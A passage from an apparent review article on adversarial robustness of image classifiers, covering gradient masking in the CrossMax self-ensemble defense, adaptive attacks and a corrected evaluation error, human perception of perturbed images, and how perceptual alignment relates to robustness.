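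The defense was based on the idea that attacks people can interpret are a sign of robustness. By that reasoning, these pictures were good evidence that the defense was robust, and more robust than the adversarially trained network. The reasoning could therefore be tested once someone measured both models' robustness with suitable attacks.

### Signs of gradient masking

Zhang and colleagues did this in a paper first released as *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024) and corrected in 2025. They began by checking whether an attacker could rely on the defense's gradients.

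One check was to plot the loss for small changes to an image. Gradient descent attacks work well when the loss changes smoothly, because the slope at one point then indicates how the loss changes nearby. The defense's loss surface was spiky, so the gradient could point up a tiny spike and away from a much larger rise a short distance off.

The other check was a unit test for attacks. The tester modifies the classifier so that an adversarial example is certain to exist within the budget, then runs the attack. A good attack should succeed every time, but against this defense the attack succeeded in only 60% of cases. So when it fails on an image with the unmodified classifier, an adversarial example may well still exist.

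CrossMax probably causes some of the spikes. In the cat example, the final scores for cat and dog differ by exactly 1, which is the difference between layer B's scores for the two classes. Small changes in layers A and C don't affect this difference, so the gradient only helps the attacker fool layer B. If layer A later comes closer than layer B to choosing "dog", the median switches to layer A and the gradient abruptly changes direction. With dozens of layers, such switches can happen constantly. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this, describing it as a "cat-and-mouse-like setup for the attacker".

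The random changes to the image add to the problem, because they make the gradient vary from run to run.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also checked for gradient masking. They replaced the last step of CrossMax with a mean in a CIFAR-100 self-ensemble with light adversarial training, and robust accuracy fell from 57.81% to 39.06%. They argued that accidental masking would have caused a much larger drop, and concluded that the method was very likely not masking gradients.

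This check was too weak to support that conclusion. Both versions kept the random changes to the image, which can mask gradients on their own. They also kept the first two steps of CrossMax, which each take a maximum and so can make the gradient jump too. Replacing the last step also produces a different classifier, whose robustness may differ for reasons unrelated to masking.

Their results also happen to show how noisy the test was. Averaging the raw scores gave 40.62% robust accuracy, while applying step 1 and then averaging gave 48.44%. But the two versions make the same predictions and have the same loss and gradients, because step 1 subtracts the same number from all of a layer's scores and so lowers every class's average by the same amount. The difference of almost eight points must come from chance, such as different random draws.

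### The adaptive attack

An attack succeeds if its perturbation fools the real model, however the attacker found it. The attacker can therefore compute the perturbation on a modified model that is easier to attack.

Zhang and colleagues strengthened the attack in stages. They replaced CrossMax with a plain mean while computing the perturbation and averaged gradients over the defense's random changes. They then tested the perturbed images on the complete defense, including CrossMax and the randomness.

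The mean is a worse way to combine the layers, but its gradient is more useful to the attacker because it averages all the layers' gradients. Every layer therefore contributes at every step, and there are no sudden switches. A perturbation that pushes most of the layers toward "dog" will usually push the median toward "dog" as well. But in the example, the mean already gives "dog" while CrossMax still gives "cat", so the attack may have to continue well after it has fooled the mean.

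Averaging the gradient over the defense's random draws keeps the part that the draws share, so the attacker stops wasting the allowed perturbation on changes that work only for one pattern of noise, which the defense will never repeat.

AutoAttack's version for randomized models also averages over random draws, but it follows the gradient of the complete classifier, so CrossMax can still mislead the attack.

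The results were very different from those of AutoAttack:

| Dataset | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | Under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 61.8% | 10.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.9% | 13.6% |

Both attacks used a budget of 8/255. The CIFAR-10 figure starts below the claimed 72% because Zhang and colleagues attacked a smaller model, based on public demonstration code, rather than the combination of three self-ensembles.

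They used only 100 images, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 6 to 19% for the CIFAR-10 result and 8 to 22% for CIFAR-100. These intervals are too wide to tell on which dataset the defense did better, but the 51-point drop on CIFAR-10 is far larger than chance could explain. The remaining accuracy is still only an upper bound on the defense's robust accuracy.

### An error in the first version

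The first version of the evaluation wrongly reported robust accuracy near zero. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's two designers, found the mistake in December 2024, when he examined the evaluators' code after his own implementation gave inconsistent results. Fort (2025) describes the error in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*.

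The attack ran in up to 20 rounds. Within each round, the code correctly kept the perturbation to 8/255. But the next round measured the limit from the image that the previous round had already perturbed, when it should have measured it from the original. The perturbation could therefore grow by up to 8/255 per round:

| Round | Largest change to a color value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8/255 |
| 2 | about 15.8/255 |
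| 3 | about 23.6/255 |
| 4 | about 30.5/255 |
| 20 | up to 160/255 |

A change of 160/255 is more than 60% of the range from black to full brightness. One of the published attacks reached about 83/255, which is easily visible. We can learn very little about robustness at 8/255 from attacks this large.

The first author, Jie Zhang, confirmed the error by email on December 10, and the senior author, Florian Tramèr, acknowledged it publicly two days later. The 10.9% and 13.6% figures come from the corrected version, which enforces the budget.

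Fort maintains that the defense has meaningful robustness. Under a correctly limited adaptive attack, he measured more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 for a model that used all 54 layers of a ResNet152. He calls this model significantly stronger than the demonstration version. He also argues that some of the successful attacks changed what people saw in the image, so perhaps they should not count as failures of the model.

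The correction raises the defense's estimated robustness from almost none to a little, which doesn't change the overall conclusion much. Fort's figure doesn't conflict with this, because it concerns a different model and falls within the uncertainty range for the smaller model, which was tested on only 100 images. His figure is also hard to assess, because he calls it preliminary, has not released the model, and doesn't report how many images he used or how strong his attack was. Even if it holds up, it is less than half of the 48% originally claimed.

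### How much robustness remains

An ordinary network and the best adversarially trained one provide the scale for these results. All figures are for 8/255.

| Classifier | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.0% | about 0% |
| The defense, adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |
| The defense, AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Leading adversarially trained network | 73.71% | 42.66% |

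The ordinary CIFAR-10 network is the undefended entry on RobustBench, with 94.78% clean accuracy. The CIFAR-100 value of about 0% follows from a test by Pérez and colleagues, in which an undefended network already failed on nearly every image at 2/255.

RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leader comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024). It was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images and has a clean accuracy of 93.68%. Another entry has a higher AutoAttack score, 75.28%, but ranks second because a better attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10%. The CIFAR-100 leader is the same kind of network that produced only "suggestive patterns" when Fort and Lakshminarayanan generated images starting from gray.

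So the defense has some robustness, unlike an ordinary network, but only about a seventh as much as the leader on CIFAR-10. Its 10.9% falls between the figures for the networks that Aggarwal and colleagues adversarially trained at 1/255 and 2/255, although they used a weaker attack.

The CIFAR-100 comparison is stronger evidence against the idea that readable attacks indicate robustness. The adversarially trained network is about three times as robust as the defense under the strongest attacks tried on each, but the defense's images were much easier to recognize. The comparison is imperfect because those images came from the four-resolution network alone, while the defense's robustness figure came from a self-ensemble. But combining layers was supposed to add robustness, so the network alone is unlikely to be more robust than the self-ensemble.

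### Similar cases

Random transformations had misled evaluators before. Zhang and colleagues mention ME-Net, a 2019 defense that deletes random pixels from an image and estimates their values from the remaining ones before classifying it. This was meant to destroy the fine structure of an adversarial perturbation while preserving the object. In 2020, Tramèr and other researchers used adaptive attacks to get past 13 published defenses, including ME-Net.

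RobustBench lists two more cases in which AutoAttack overestimated robustness, neither of which depends on random inputs. One defense added a block based on differential equations to an adversarially trained network, and AutoAttack measured the defended network's robust accuracy at 71.28%. When testers computed perturbations on the original network and applied them to the defended one, its robust accuracy fell to 64.20%, slightly below that of the original network. As with CrossMax, attacking a simpler substitute worked better than attacking the complete defense.

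The other, called k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so small changes to the image can abruptly change which activations are kept. Its score fell from 18.50% under AutoAttack to 7.40% under repeated attacks that use no gradients. An adaptive attack on a related model reduced that model's score to 0.16%.

An independent attempt to reproduce the layer ensemble also had disappointing results. In *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, a master's thesis at TU Wien, Jabary (2025) first rebuilt the defense from the paper, then switched to the designers' code when they released it. The code contained several improvements that the paper didn't mention, such as randomly shuffling the order of the resolutions.

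Jabary tried every combination of three additions to training: the random noise and shifts, the shuffling, and light adversarial training. Shuffling alone made the model less robust, while all three together gave the best results. In the main experiments, which used only CIFAR-10, he compared models trained with all three to models trained with none.

PGD could reduce accuracy almost to zero without the additions, but the same attacks reduced it only slightly once they were included. Jabary concluded that the layer ensemble is promising but can't achieve the best robustness without adversarial training.

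That conclusion is plausible, but the main experiments don't quite establish it. The models that failed had neither the noise nor the adversarial training, whereas the original claim was about models with noise but no adversarial training. Testing that combination with PGD would have been more informative.

Jabary also found in the thesis that attacks on the ensemble itself were generally ineffective, while attacks on individual layers could do serious damage. If gradients were a reliable guide, attacking the whole ensemble should be the best way to fool it. The failure of those attacks could mean that the ensemble is robust, but they would also fail if CrossMax masks the gradient, as the evaluation by Zhang and colleagues indicates.

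### Why the attacks looked meaningful

If most of the robustness was an artifact, something else must explain much of the images' clarity. The defense's own transformations are a good candidate.

An attacker who follows the gradient of this defense has to go back through the four copies to reach the original image. Leaving aside the changes to contrast and color, the gradient is

∇ₓL = Σᵣ Tᵣᵀ Dᵣᵀ gᵣ

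Here gᵣ is the gradient with respect to the copy at resolution r, Dᵣ shrinks the image to that resolution, and Tᵣ is the random shift. In the smallest copy, each pixel corresponds to a block of 8 by 8 pixels in the original. If shrinking averages over the block, Dᵣᵀ gives all 64 pixels the same gradient. Every step of the attack therefore contains broad, smooth patches, along with finer detail from the larger copies.

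This is almost the same as the multi-resolution attack on CLIP, except that the attacker takes plain gradient steps and the resolutions come from the classifier.

The noise and shifts have a similar effect. A shift of up to three pixels in each direction has 49 possible values. If the attack draws a new shift at each of its 400 steps, it tries each one about eight times, with different noise each time. The finished image is therefore the result of averaging over many shifts and noise samples, even if the attacker never averages deliberately.

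The comparison with the other two networks was therefore unequal. The ordinary ResNet152 and the adversarially trained network had no random changes or extra resolutions, so plain gradient steps against them lacked this smoothing. Adding the same techniques to those attacks might have made the images clearer, as it did with CLIP, without changing either network's robustness.

As with CLIP, the transformations can't be the whole explanation. The network must have learned what apples look like. The success of its images with the other two networks also suggests this. Training on four noisy resolutions may have helped by making the network rely more on large shapes and less on fine texture. This shift could also explain some of the robustness that survived the adaptive attack.

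It is harder to say how much each contributed, because nobody has reported growing images from the trained network with its random changes switched off. A mixed explanation would at least fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that only some of the small perturbations, at 8/255, were readable.

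## Whether a successful attack has changed what people see

Attacks on some classifiers may look meaningful because they change what people see. Fort argues that this can happen even when perturbations are limited to 8/255, and that such attacks should not count as failures of the model.

### Fort's argument and demonstration

If an attack turns a blurry horse into something people would call a dog, a classifier that always agrees with people would switch to "dog", and the benchmark would record an error. A classifier that still answered "horse" would be marked correct, although people would say it is wrong. Robust accuracy would therefore understate how well the first classifier performs.

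A successful attack could plausibly change what people see in CIFAR images, which are so small that they can be hard to recognize even before an attack. Fort attacked a version of the disputed defense with perturbations within 8/255 and reports that the successful ones "not infrequently" affected people in the same way as the model.

His published evidence is a demonstration with two CIFAR-100 images in a lecture at the EPFL AI Center in November 2024. The attack had changed the model's answer from "house" to "road" for one image and from "sea" to "mountain" for the other. The audience chose from a limited set of classes and overwhelmingly agreed with the model's new answers.

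Two hand-picked images can show that such cases exist, but not how common they are. Fort gives no vote counts and doesn't list the options. If "house", the original answer, was not among them, nobody could have chosen it. He also doesn't report how people classified the unperturbed images, or images with an equally large but meaningless perturbation. Even without an attack, some people might mistake a small, blurry house for a road.

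A short list of possible answers can make people seem to agree with a machine. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, concluded that people can anticipate how a machine will label adversarial images, even ones that look like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that this agreement was weak and depended on the images and the answers on offer. It dropped to near chance when they controlled for such factors, and the agreement they did find seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as color. Many of these images were not subtly altered photographs, so the dispute doesn't settle Fort's claim.

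People can also notice a perturbation without seeing a different object. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people judged whether images contained a perturbation, after seeing an image perturbed at 8/255 as an example of a highly perturbed one. Fort's argument requires people to see a different object, not just notice a change or slightly prefer the target class when they have to choose.

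### Small effects from ordinary networks

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) reports the first controlled test of whether adversarial perturbations affect people. The researchers computed the perturbations against an ensemble of ten ImageNet networks, with an added layer that blurred the image roughly as the eye does. The maximum perturbation was 32/255, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

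The 38 participants saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns that cut short their processing of the image. They then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph, which kept its size and general texture but broke its match with the picture. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the upright ones succeeded on 57% to 89%.

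*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) found that people made more errors with the upright perturbations. The difference was 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval), or about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

In another condition, neither answer was correct. Participants might see an airplane perturbed toward "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They picked the targeted class more often than chance, so the perturbations did more than make the images harder to see.

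Elsayed and colleagues say that their perturbations generally did not change the class for people with unlimited time. A later cat-and-dog test by Veerabadran and colleagues supports this. With no time limit, people made errors on only 13.5% of the perturbed images, even at a perturbation size of 32/255, compared with 8.9% of those with flipped perturbations.

Veerabadran and colleagues also looked for effects at much smaller budgets, from 2/255 to 16/255. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph for as long as they liked. In the most informative experiment, with 389 people, each version was perturbed toward a different wrong class. For example, participants might have to say which of two pictures of an omelet looked more like a cat. They couldn't use the original object to choose, so even a faint influence from the perturbations would show up.

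At a perturbation budget of 2/255, people chose the version that the perturbation favored on 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. We would expect that rate if the perturbation decided 4% of the choices and people guessed on the rest. A network that had not been used to compute the perturbations chose the favored version on 85.3% of trials. The human effect grew with the budget and averaged 5 to 7 percentage points above chance across all four budgets.

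This is good evidence that tiny perturbations can influence people, but not that people saw the omelet as a cat. When participants had to name single images, they made relatively few errors even with perturbations of 16/255. Veerabadran and colleagues concluded that the perturbations didn't change the apparent class.

Neither study used source networks known to be robust. Elsayed and colleagues mention only one adversarially trained network, which was one of their two test networks. Veerabadran and colleagues used six highly accurate ImageNet networks and describe no adversarial training. Their attack averaged over these networks and over random rotations, shifts and changes of scale.

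So perturbations can be meaningful to people even when they come from fragile networks. Averaging probably makes them more so. Elsayed and colleagues perturbed one cat image toward "dog" using ensembles of one to ten networks, and the result looked markedly less like a dog when they used fewer networks. This was only an informal check on one image, but it fits the 80.7% recognition rate that Menn and colleagues found for averaged perturbations.

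The kind of network also matters. Veerabadran and colleagues perturbed the same photograph at 16/255 using either convolutional networks or vision transformers. People asked which version looked more like the target class tended to choose the one made with transformers. The transformers' perturbations contained more edges, and people's preference for an image was weakly correlated with how many more edges its perturbation had. The two groups of networks had similar accuracy and the same training data, so people can respond more strongly to one network's perturbations for reasons other than adversarial training.

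### Large effects from robust networks

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found much larger effects in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They ran PGD on one ResNet50 network at a time, without averaging over noise. One network had ordinary training, and three had adversarial training at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. In total, 119 people saw the images for 200 milliseconds each and chose from nine animal categories, including the image's original category.

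With an L2 budget of 30, untargeted perturbations from the network trained at a budget of 3 changed people's answers about 90% of the time. Targeted perturbations led people to choose the intended category 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Perturbations of the same size from the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. Blending in a photograph of the target category within the budget of 30 also had almost no effect.

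In this experiment, unlike in the ensemble studies, people named a different object. Brief viewing doesn't seem to be the main reason, since the results were similar for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

However, the budget was large. An L2 length of 30 is equivalent to changing every color value in an ImageNet-sized image by almost 20/255, while changing every value by 8/255 gives a length of only about 12. On the measure Gaziv and colleagues used to compare networks, their most effective network needed an L2 budget of about 9 before people chose the target 10% of the time. Some people may therefore see a different object at 8/255, but the effect is far weaker than at a budget of 30.

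The perturbation also had to be about twice as large for people as for a second robust network of the same kind to cause the same level of disruption. Between those two sizes, an attack can cause real errors by the network, because most people still see the original object. At larger sizes, the attack may also have changed what people see.

This comparison supports a limited version of the robustness explanation. Under the same plain attack, perturbations from a robust network strongly affected people, while those from an ordinary network did not. The ensemble studies show that this difference is less reliable when the attacker averages over several networks. They also used a more sensitive test, because asking people to choose between two altered omelet images can reveal an influence too weak to change what they call a single image.

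### How often strong attacks mislead people

The most relevant human data for CIFAR-10 come from Bartoldson et al., whose leading robust network failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack at 8/255. Three members of the research team classified these perturbed images at their own pace, choosing from all ten classes, and then classified the unperturbed versions. GPT-4 was a fourth rater for the perturbed images.

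The human raters were on average about 25 percentage points less accurate on the perturbed images than on the clean ones, and each rater's accuracy dropped by at least 21 points. This is a large drop for a perturbation budget that researchers often call imperceptible.

Bartoldson et al. estimate that people would classify 90.46% of the perturbed test set correctly. They assume that people would make errors only on the 2,629 difficult images and get the other 7,371 right, so the estimate implies about 64% accuracy on the difficult ones. The attack causes only some of these errors. A drop of 25 points on 2,629 images is about 660 extra errors per person, or 6.6% of the test set. People would probably have misclassified the other 3% or so without the attack.

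An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters classified it correctly, or if one did with high confidence. The other 727 images, about 7% of the test set, were invalid. Of these, 39% were "deceptive", meaning that most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network. The rest were ambiguous, with no clearly visible object. Only the deceptive images fully fit Fort's argument, since the network's new answer isn't correct just because people can't identify the image.

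Excluding the invalid images raised the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. A correction of that size matters, but it would not make a fragile classifier look robust.

These figures are rough because the only raters were three members of the research team. They saw the perturbed version of each image first, which may have helped them with the clean one. There was also no control using random or flipped perturbations of the same size, so we can't tell how many errors came from meaningful changes rather than from loss of detail.

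### Training a model to change its answer when people would

In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) tried to account during training for perturbations that change what a person sees in an image. They call the label a person would give the "oracle" label. From examples, they judged that perturbations of CIFAR-10 images are imperceptible at 8/255, sometimes change the oracle label at 16/255 and often change it at 32/255. Low-contrast images changed at smaller perturbations than high-contrast ones.

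Their view of 8/255 conflicts with the results from Bartoldson et al., whose raters systematically classified thousands of images. But those images came from attacks on a more robust network, so the perturbations may have been more deceptive.

Standard adversarial training has a problem at larger budgets because the network must learn to answer "frog" even when a perturbed image of a frog looks partly like a deer. When Addepalli and colleagues raised the training budget from 8/255 to 16/255, the clean accuracy of a network trained with PGD fell from 81.12% to 64.93%.

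Their alternative, oracle-aligned adversarial training, begins with ordinary adversarial training at smaller budgets. Once the budget passes 12/255, it alternates between two kinds of perturbed image. For images that may have changed class, the network learns to match a mixture of two of its own predictions:

α · f(x) + (1 − α) · f(x + δ)

Here f(x) is the prediction for the clean image and δ is a perturbation at least as large as the one in training. If the network gives "frog" a probability of 0.9 for the clean image and 0.1 for the heavily perturbed one, and α is 0.75, the target probability is 0.7. The network can then give "frog" a lower probability as the frog starts to look like a deer.

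The other images are meant to keep their class. The attack creates them by raising the classification loss while penalizing perceptual distance from the original. LPIPS measures this distance by comparing the two images' features inside a neural network, and it matches human judgments of similarity fairly well. The network must give each of these images the same prediction as its clean version.

Addepalli and colleagues' method gave a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 a robust accuracy of 22.05% under AutoAttack at 16/255, compared with 19.23% for the strongest earlier method they tested. At 8/255, robust accuracy rose from 49.87% to 50.88%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 80%. Under two gradient-free attacks at 16/255, which they consider less likely to change the oracle label, robust accuracy rose from 27.20% to 29.56%.

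These gains suggest that treating the two kinds of image differently is useful in training. They don't measure how often a 16/255 perturbation changes what people see, because the method uses the network's prediction in place of a human answer.

A newer study, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), gives a reason not to rely on that substitute. It used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust ImageNet networks disagreed. For example, one might answer "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people chose between the two answers with no time limit, and ten of them judged each picture.

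Each of the four networks agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures designed to make it disagree with another network. A person's choice matched the majority answer of the other participants 85% to 87% of the time. The two networks compared on each picture always gave different answers, so their average agreement with people had to be 50%, but a network that classified the pictures as people do could still have scored far higher than the others. No network did, even on pictures where all ten people agreed.

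Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust networks that they had not used to make the pictures. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The study shows that a robust network can confidently name an object when most people see something else, so the network's answer can't establish that an attack has changed what people see. The study doesn't measure how often an attack at 8/255 makes such a change, because its pictures were not small perturbations of photographs.

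People don't always agree on what an image shows. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes images made to lie near the boundary between two of a network's classes, such as frog and turtle. People took longer to answer when their answers varied more. If only one person labels an ambiguous image, a split in opinion could look like a clear change of class.

### Could this explain the defense's lost accuracy?

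On CIFAR-10, the defense's robust accuracy was 50.9 points lower under the adaptive attack by Zhang and colleagues than under AutoAttack. Fort's argument could explain the whole difference only if nearly every additional successful attack changed what people see.

Nobody appears to have tested people on these images, but the study by Bartoldson et al. allows a rough estimate. Their network had a clean accuracy of 93.68%, so it misclassified about 632 of the 2,629 images even without an attack. The attack caused the errors on the other 1,997. The table generously assumes that all the invalid images were among these 1,997, and that attacks on the disputed defense change what people see equally often.

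| Images counted as changed | Number | Share of successful attacks | Part of the 50.9-point drop explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 284 | 14% | 7 points |
| Deceptive or ambiguous | 727 | 36% | 19 points |
| Needed to explain the whole drop | 1,997 | 100% | 51 points |

Even with the broader definition, about 32 points of the drop remain unexplained. The true share for the defense could be higher, because its perturbations may be unusually meaningful to people. It could also be lower, because the adaptive attack made the defense misclassify many images that a more robust network would have classified correctly, and those images may have needed less visible changes.

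The uncertainty is greater on CIFAR-100, where the drop was 34.3 points. Some of its classes, such as different kinds of tree, are very similar, so a small change may more easily alter people's answers. Fort's two examples also came from this dataset. But if the same 36% applied, changed images would explain only about 12 of those points.

Even these estimates may undercount the classifier's errors, because an attack normally stops at one perturbation that works. If that perturbation makes a house look like a road, another may fool the classifier while people still see a house. Before counting the image as a success for the classifier, a tester should search for such a perturbation, for example by running the adaptive attack with the LPIPS penalty that Addepalli and colleagues used.

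## Whether alignment rises with robustness across networks

Among adversarially trained networks, more robust ones generally show more alignment. Training too heavily for robustness can reverse this trend, and the trend is weak or absent among networks trained in other ways. It also depends on how researchers measure alignment.

### Off-manifold robustness

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* offers an explanation for why robust networks show alignment. Like Carbone and colleagues, Srinivas and colleagues picture natural images as a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all images. Turning a dog's head slightly produces another natural image, so the change stays on the surface, while adding static moves the image off it. A network is off-manifold robust if its output is less sensitive to changes off the surface than to changes along it.

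To measure this, take random noise u, keep only the part u_off that leads off the surface, and compare the effects of the two on the network's output f:

E[ (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² ] / E[ (f(x + u) − f(x))² ]

For very small noise, this ratio equals the share of the gradient's squared length that comes from its component off the surface. If a gradient has a component of length 3 along the surface and 4 off it, the ratio is 16/25, or 64%, so the gradient should look largely like static. If training shortens the off-surface component to 1 and leaves the other unchanged, the ratio falls to 1/10, or 10%, and the gradient points mostly toward other natural images.

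The theory also predicts what such a gradient should look like. An ideal classifier would give each class its true probability, and by Bayes' rule its gradient would be

∇ₓ log p(y | x) = ∇ₓ log p(x | y) − Σⱼ p(j | x) · ∇ₓ log p(x | j)

The term ∇ₓ log p(x | y), called the score, is the gradient of the data's log-density for class y. It points in the direction that makes the image a more probable example of that class. Every score points along the surface, so the ideal classifier's gradient does too. A background that is equally common in all classes adds the same amount to every score, so it cancels out of that gradient, leaving only what distinguishes the classes.

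Training for robustness may bring real networks closer to ideal classifiers. A penalty on the gradient's length penalizes sensitivity in all directions, but a network needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell cats from dogs. It can lose sensitivity to off-surface changes without becoming less accurate on natural images, so the penalty should remove mainly the off-surface part of the gradient. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof of this step.

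### Alignment peaks at intermediate robustness

The researchers tested the idea on CIFAR-10 by training ResNet-18 networks with several methods, including adversarial training, noisy training images and a penalty on gradient length. They varied the strength of each method from almost nothing to far too much. They located the surface around each image with an autoencoder, a network that here compresses an image to 128 numbers and reconstructs it from them.

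They measured alignment by comparing a network's input gradient with the score, which they estimated with a diffusion model. Their measure is 1 minus the LPIPS distance between the two, so higher values mean greater similarity. As the training for robustness got stronger, the networks went through three stages:

| Stage | Sensitivity off the surface | Sensitivity along the surface | Accuracy | Alignment |
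|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High | Normal | High | Low |
| "Bayes-aligned" robustness | Low | Normal | High | Highest |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Low | Falls steeply | Falls |

The decline at the end makes sense, because if a network's output barely changes when a cat turns into a dog, its gradient can't show clearly how to turn one into the other. Alignment also peaked and then fell on a version of ImageNet shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. On full-size ImageNet, alignment rose with robustness, but Srinivas and colleagues used existing robust networks there and trained no excessively robust ones.

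The curves plot alignment against the strength of the training method, not against robust accuracy. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so it must eventually fall in the excessive stage too, and it might peak at about the same point as alignment. The peak in alignment therefore doesn't show that the networks with the highest robust accuracy have poor alignment.

The CIFAR-10 measure, which adds up the gradients of all ten class scores, can also change when the network's predictions don't. The gradient of a single class, which gave similar curves, can too.

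A simpler experiment supports the idea that robust networks ignore what doesn't matter for the task. Srinivas and colleagues placed the letter "A" above or below each handwritten digit and added noise to either the letter or the digit. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the irrelevant letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network.

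### The perceptual manifolds of 18 networks

Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, one ordinary and 17 adversarially trained. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images to which it confidently assigns that class:

{ x : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

This set depends on the network, unlike the surface of natural images, which depends only on the data. To sample from it, they started with uniform random noise, followed the gradient toward the class and stopped as soon as the network's confidence passed 0.9.

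They then estimated how many dimensions the samples occupy. The eigenvalues λⱼ of the samples' covariance matrix give the variance along each independent direction, and the participation ratio combines them into an effective number of dimensions:

( Σⱼ λⱼ )² / Σⱼ λⱼ²

With three eigenvalues of 1, the ratio is 9/3 = 3, because the samples vary equally in three directions. With eigenvalues of 8, 1 and 1, it is 100/66, or about 1.5, because most of the variation is in one direction. For CIFAR-10 images, the ratio can be at most 3,072.

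Natural images of a single class had a participation ratio of about 10, while the ordinary network's samples had one of about 3,060. The samples' ratio tended to fall as robust accuracy rose, but even for the most robust networks it was about 250, roughly 25 times the value for natural images.

The samples themselves became recognizable only at high levels of robustness. For four of the networks, Salvatore and colleagues show a sample from every class:

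| Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Recognizable samples | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | About 3,060 on average |
| 43.21% | None | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) |
| 60.04% | Dog, horse | 307 and 289 |
| 71.07% | Horse, dog, deer | 140, 133 and 80 |

For the last two networks, the table gives the ratio only for the recognizable classes, which had the lowest ratios. The researchers judged recognizability by eye. They may have missed a few recognizable cases, because the search failed for horses on the leading network by Bartoldson et al. and for dogs on another robust network.

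On ImageNet, participation ratios also fell as robustness rose, and samples from the more robust networks contained textures and parts of objects. But even for the most robust networks, the main directions of variation in the CIFAR-10 samples overlapped with those of natural images barely more than chance would predict.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that high dimension is what makes networks fragile, because a set that fills most of image space is close to every image. In a simplified model, the expected squared distance from a random image to a large d-dimensional set is

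(3,072 − d) / 6

The distance is 2 for a set with 3,060 dimensions and about 470 for one with 250. In the real networks, noise was also farther from the manifolds of lower dimension. Distances from photographs were slightly shorter and correlated strongly with those from noise.

### The starting image and the stopping rule

The high dimension of the ordinary network's samples may come largely from the starting noise. Uniform noise varies equally in every direction, so the starting images already have a participation ratio of 3,072. If a tiny change is enough to reach 0.9 confidence, the finished samples are almost the same as the starting images and must have nearly the same ratio. The samples' ratio of 3,060 is therefore good evidence that the manifold passes close to almost any noise image, but weaker evidence about its overall shape. The measurements of dimension and distance are also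 not independent, since a short search leaves most of the noise in place.

The starting image and stopping rule can also explain why attacks on a less robust network produced more recognizable images. The CIFAR-10 network that Aggarwal and colleagues trained at 1/255 had less than 5% accuracy at 8/255, yet attacks on it turned cats into recognizable dogs. Attacks on Salvatore and colleagues' network with 43% robust accuracy produced nothing recognizable. Aggarwal and colleagues started from photographs, so the attack could reshape an existing animal instead of building one from noise. They also allowed changes of up to 32/255, which may have taken the images well past the point where the network first became confident.

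Continuing from a photograph tests whether the network's gradient can lead to a recognizable dog. Robustness depends more closely on whether the network is already confident before a dog appears, which can be checked by stopping at 0.9. Running every search for the same number of steps would show how much the stopping rule affects the results.

### Less alignment in more accurate networks

In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) found a very different trend in 283 ImageNet networks, most of them undefended. For each of 1,000 images, they used PGD to search for the smallest L2 perturbation that changed a network's prediction. They call the average size of these perturbations the network's perturbation tolerance.

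The measure of alignment was the rank correlation between each perturbation and a ClickMe map, on which people had marked the parts of an object that help to identify it. A high correlation means that the attack changed mainly those parts.

More accurate networks tolerated larger perturbations, but the perturbations were less aligned. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.70 with tolerance and −0.53 with alignment. MixNet-L, at 78.98% accuracy, had an alignment of 0.38. The most accurate network, at 89.57%, had an alignment of −0.15 because attacks on it mainly changed the background.

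Two groups of networks partly avoided this trade-off. The adversarially trained ones had high tolerance and moderate alignment. Linsley and colleagues trained another 14 networks to make their gradients resemble the ClickMe maps, and these had the most aligned attacks. One of them, a ResNet-50, was 14% more accurate than an adversarially trained version, though its tolerance was lower (14.69 compared with 23.95). This fits the finding by Ganz and colleagues that training for alignment can add robustness.

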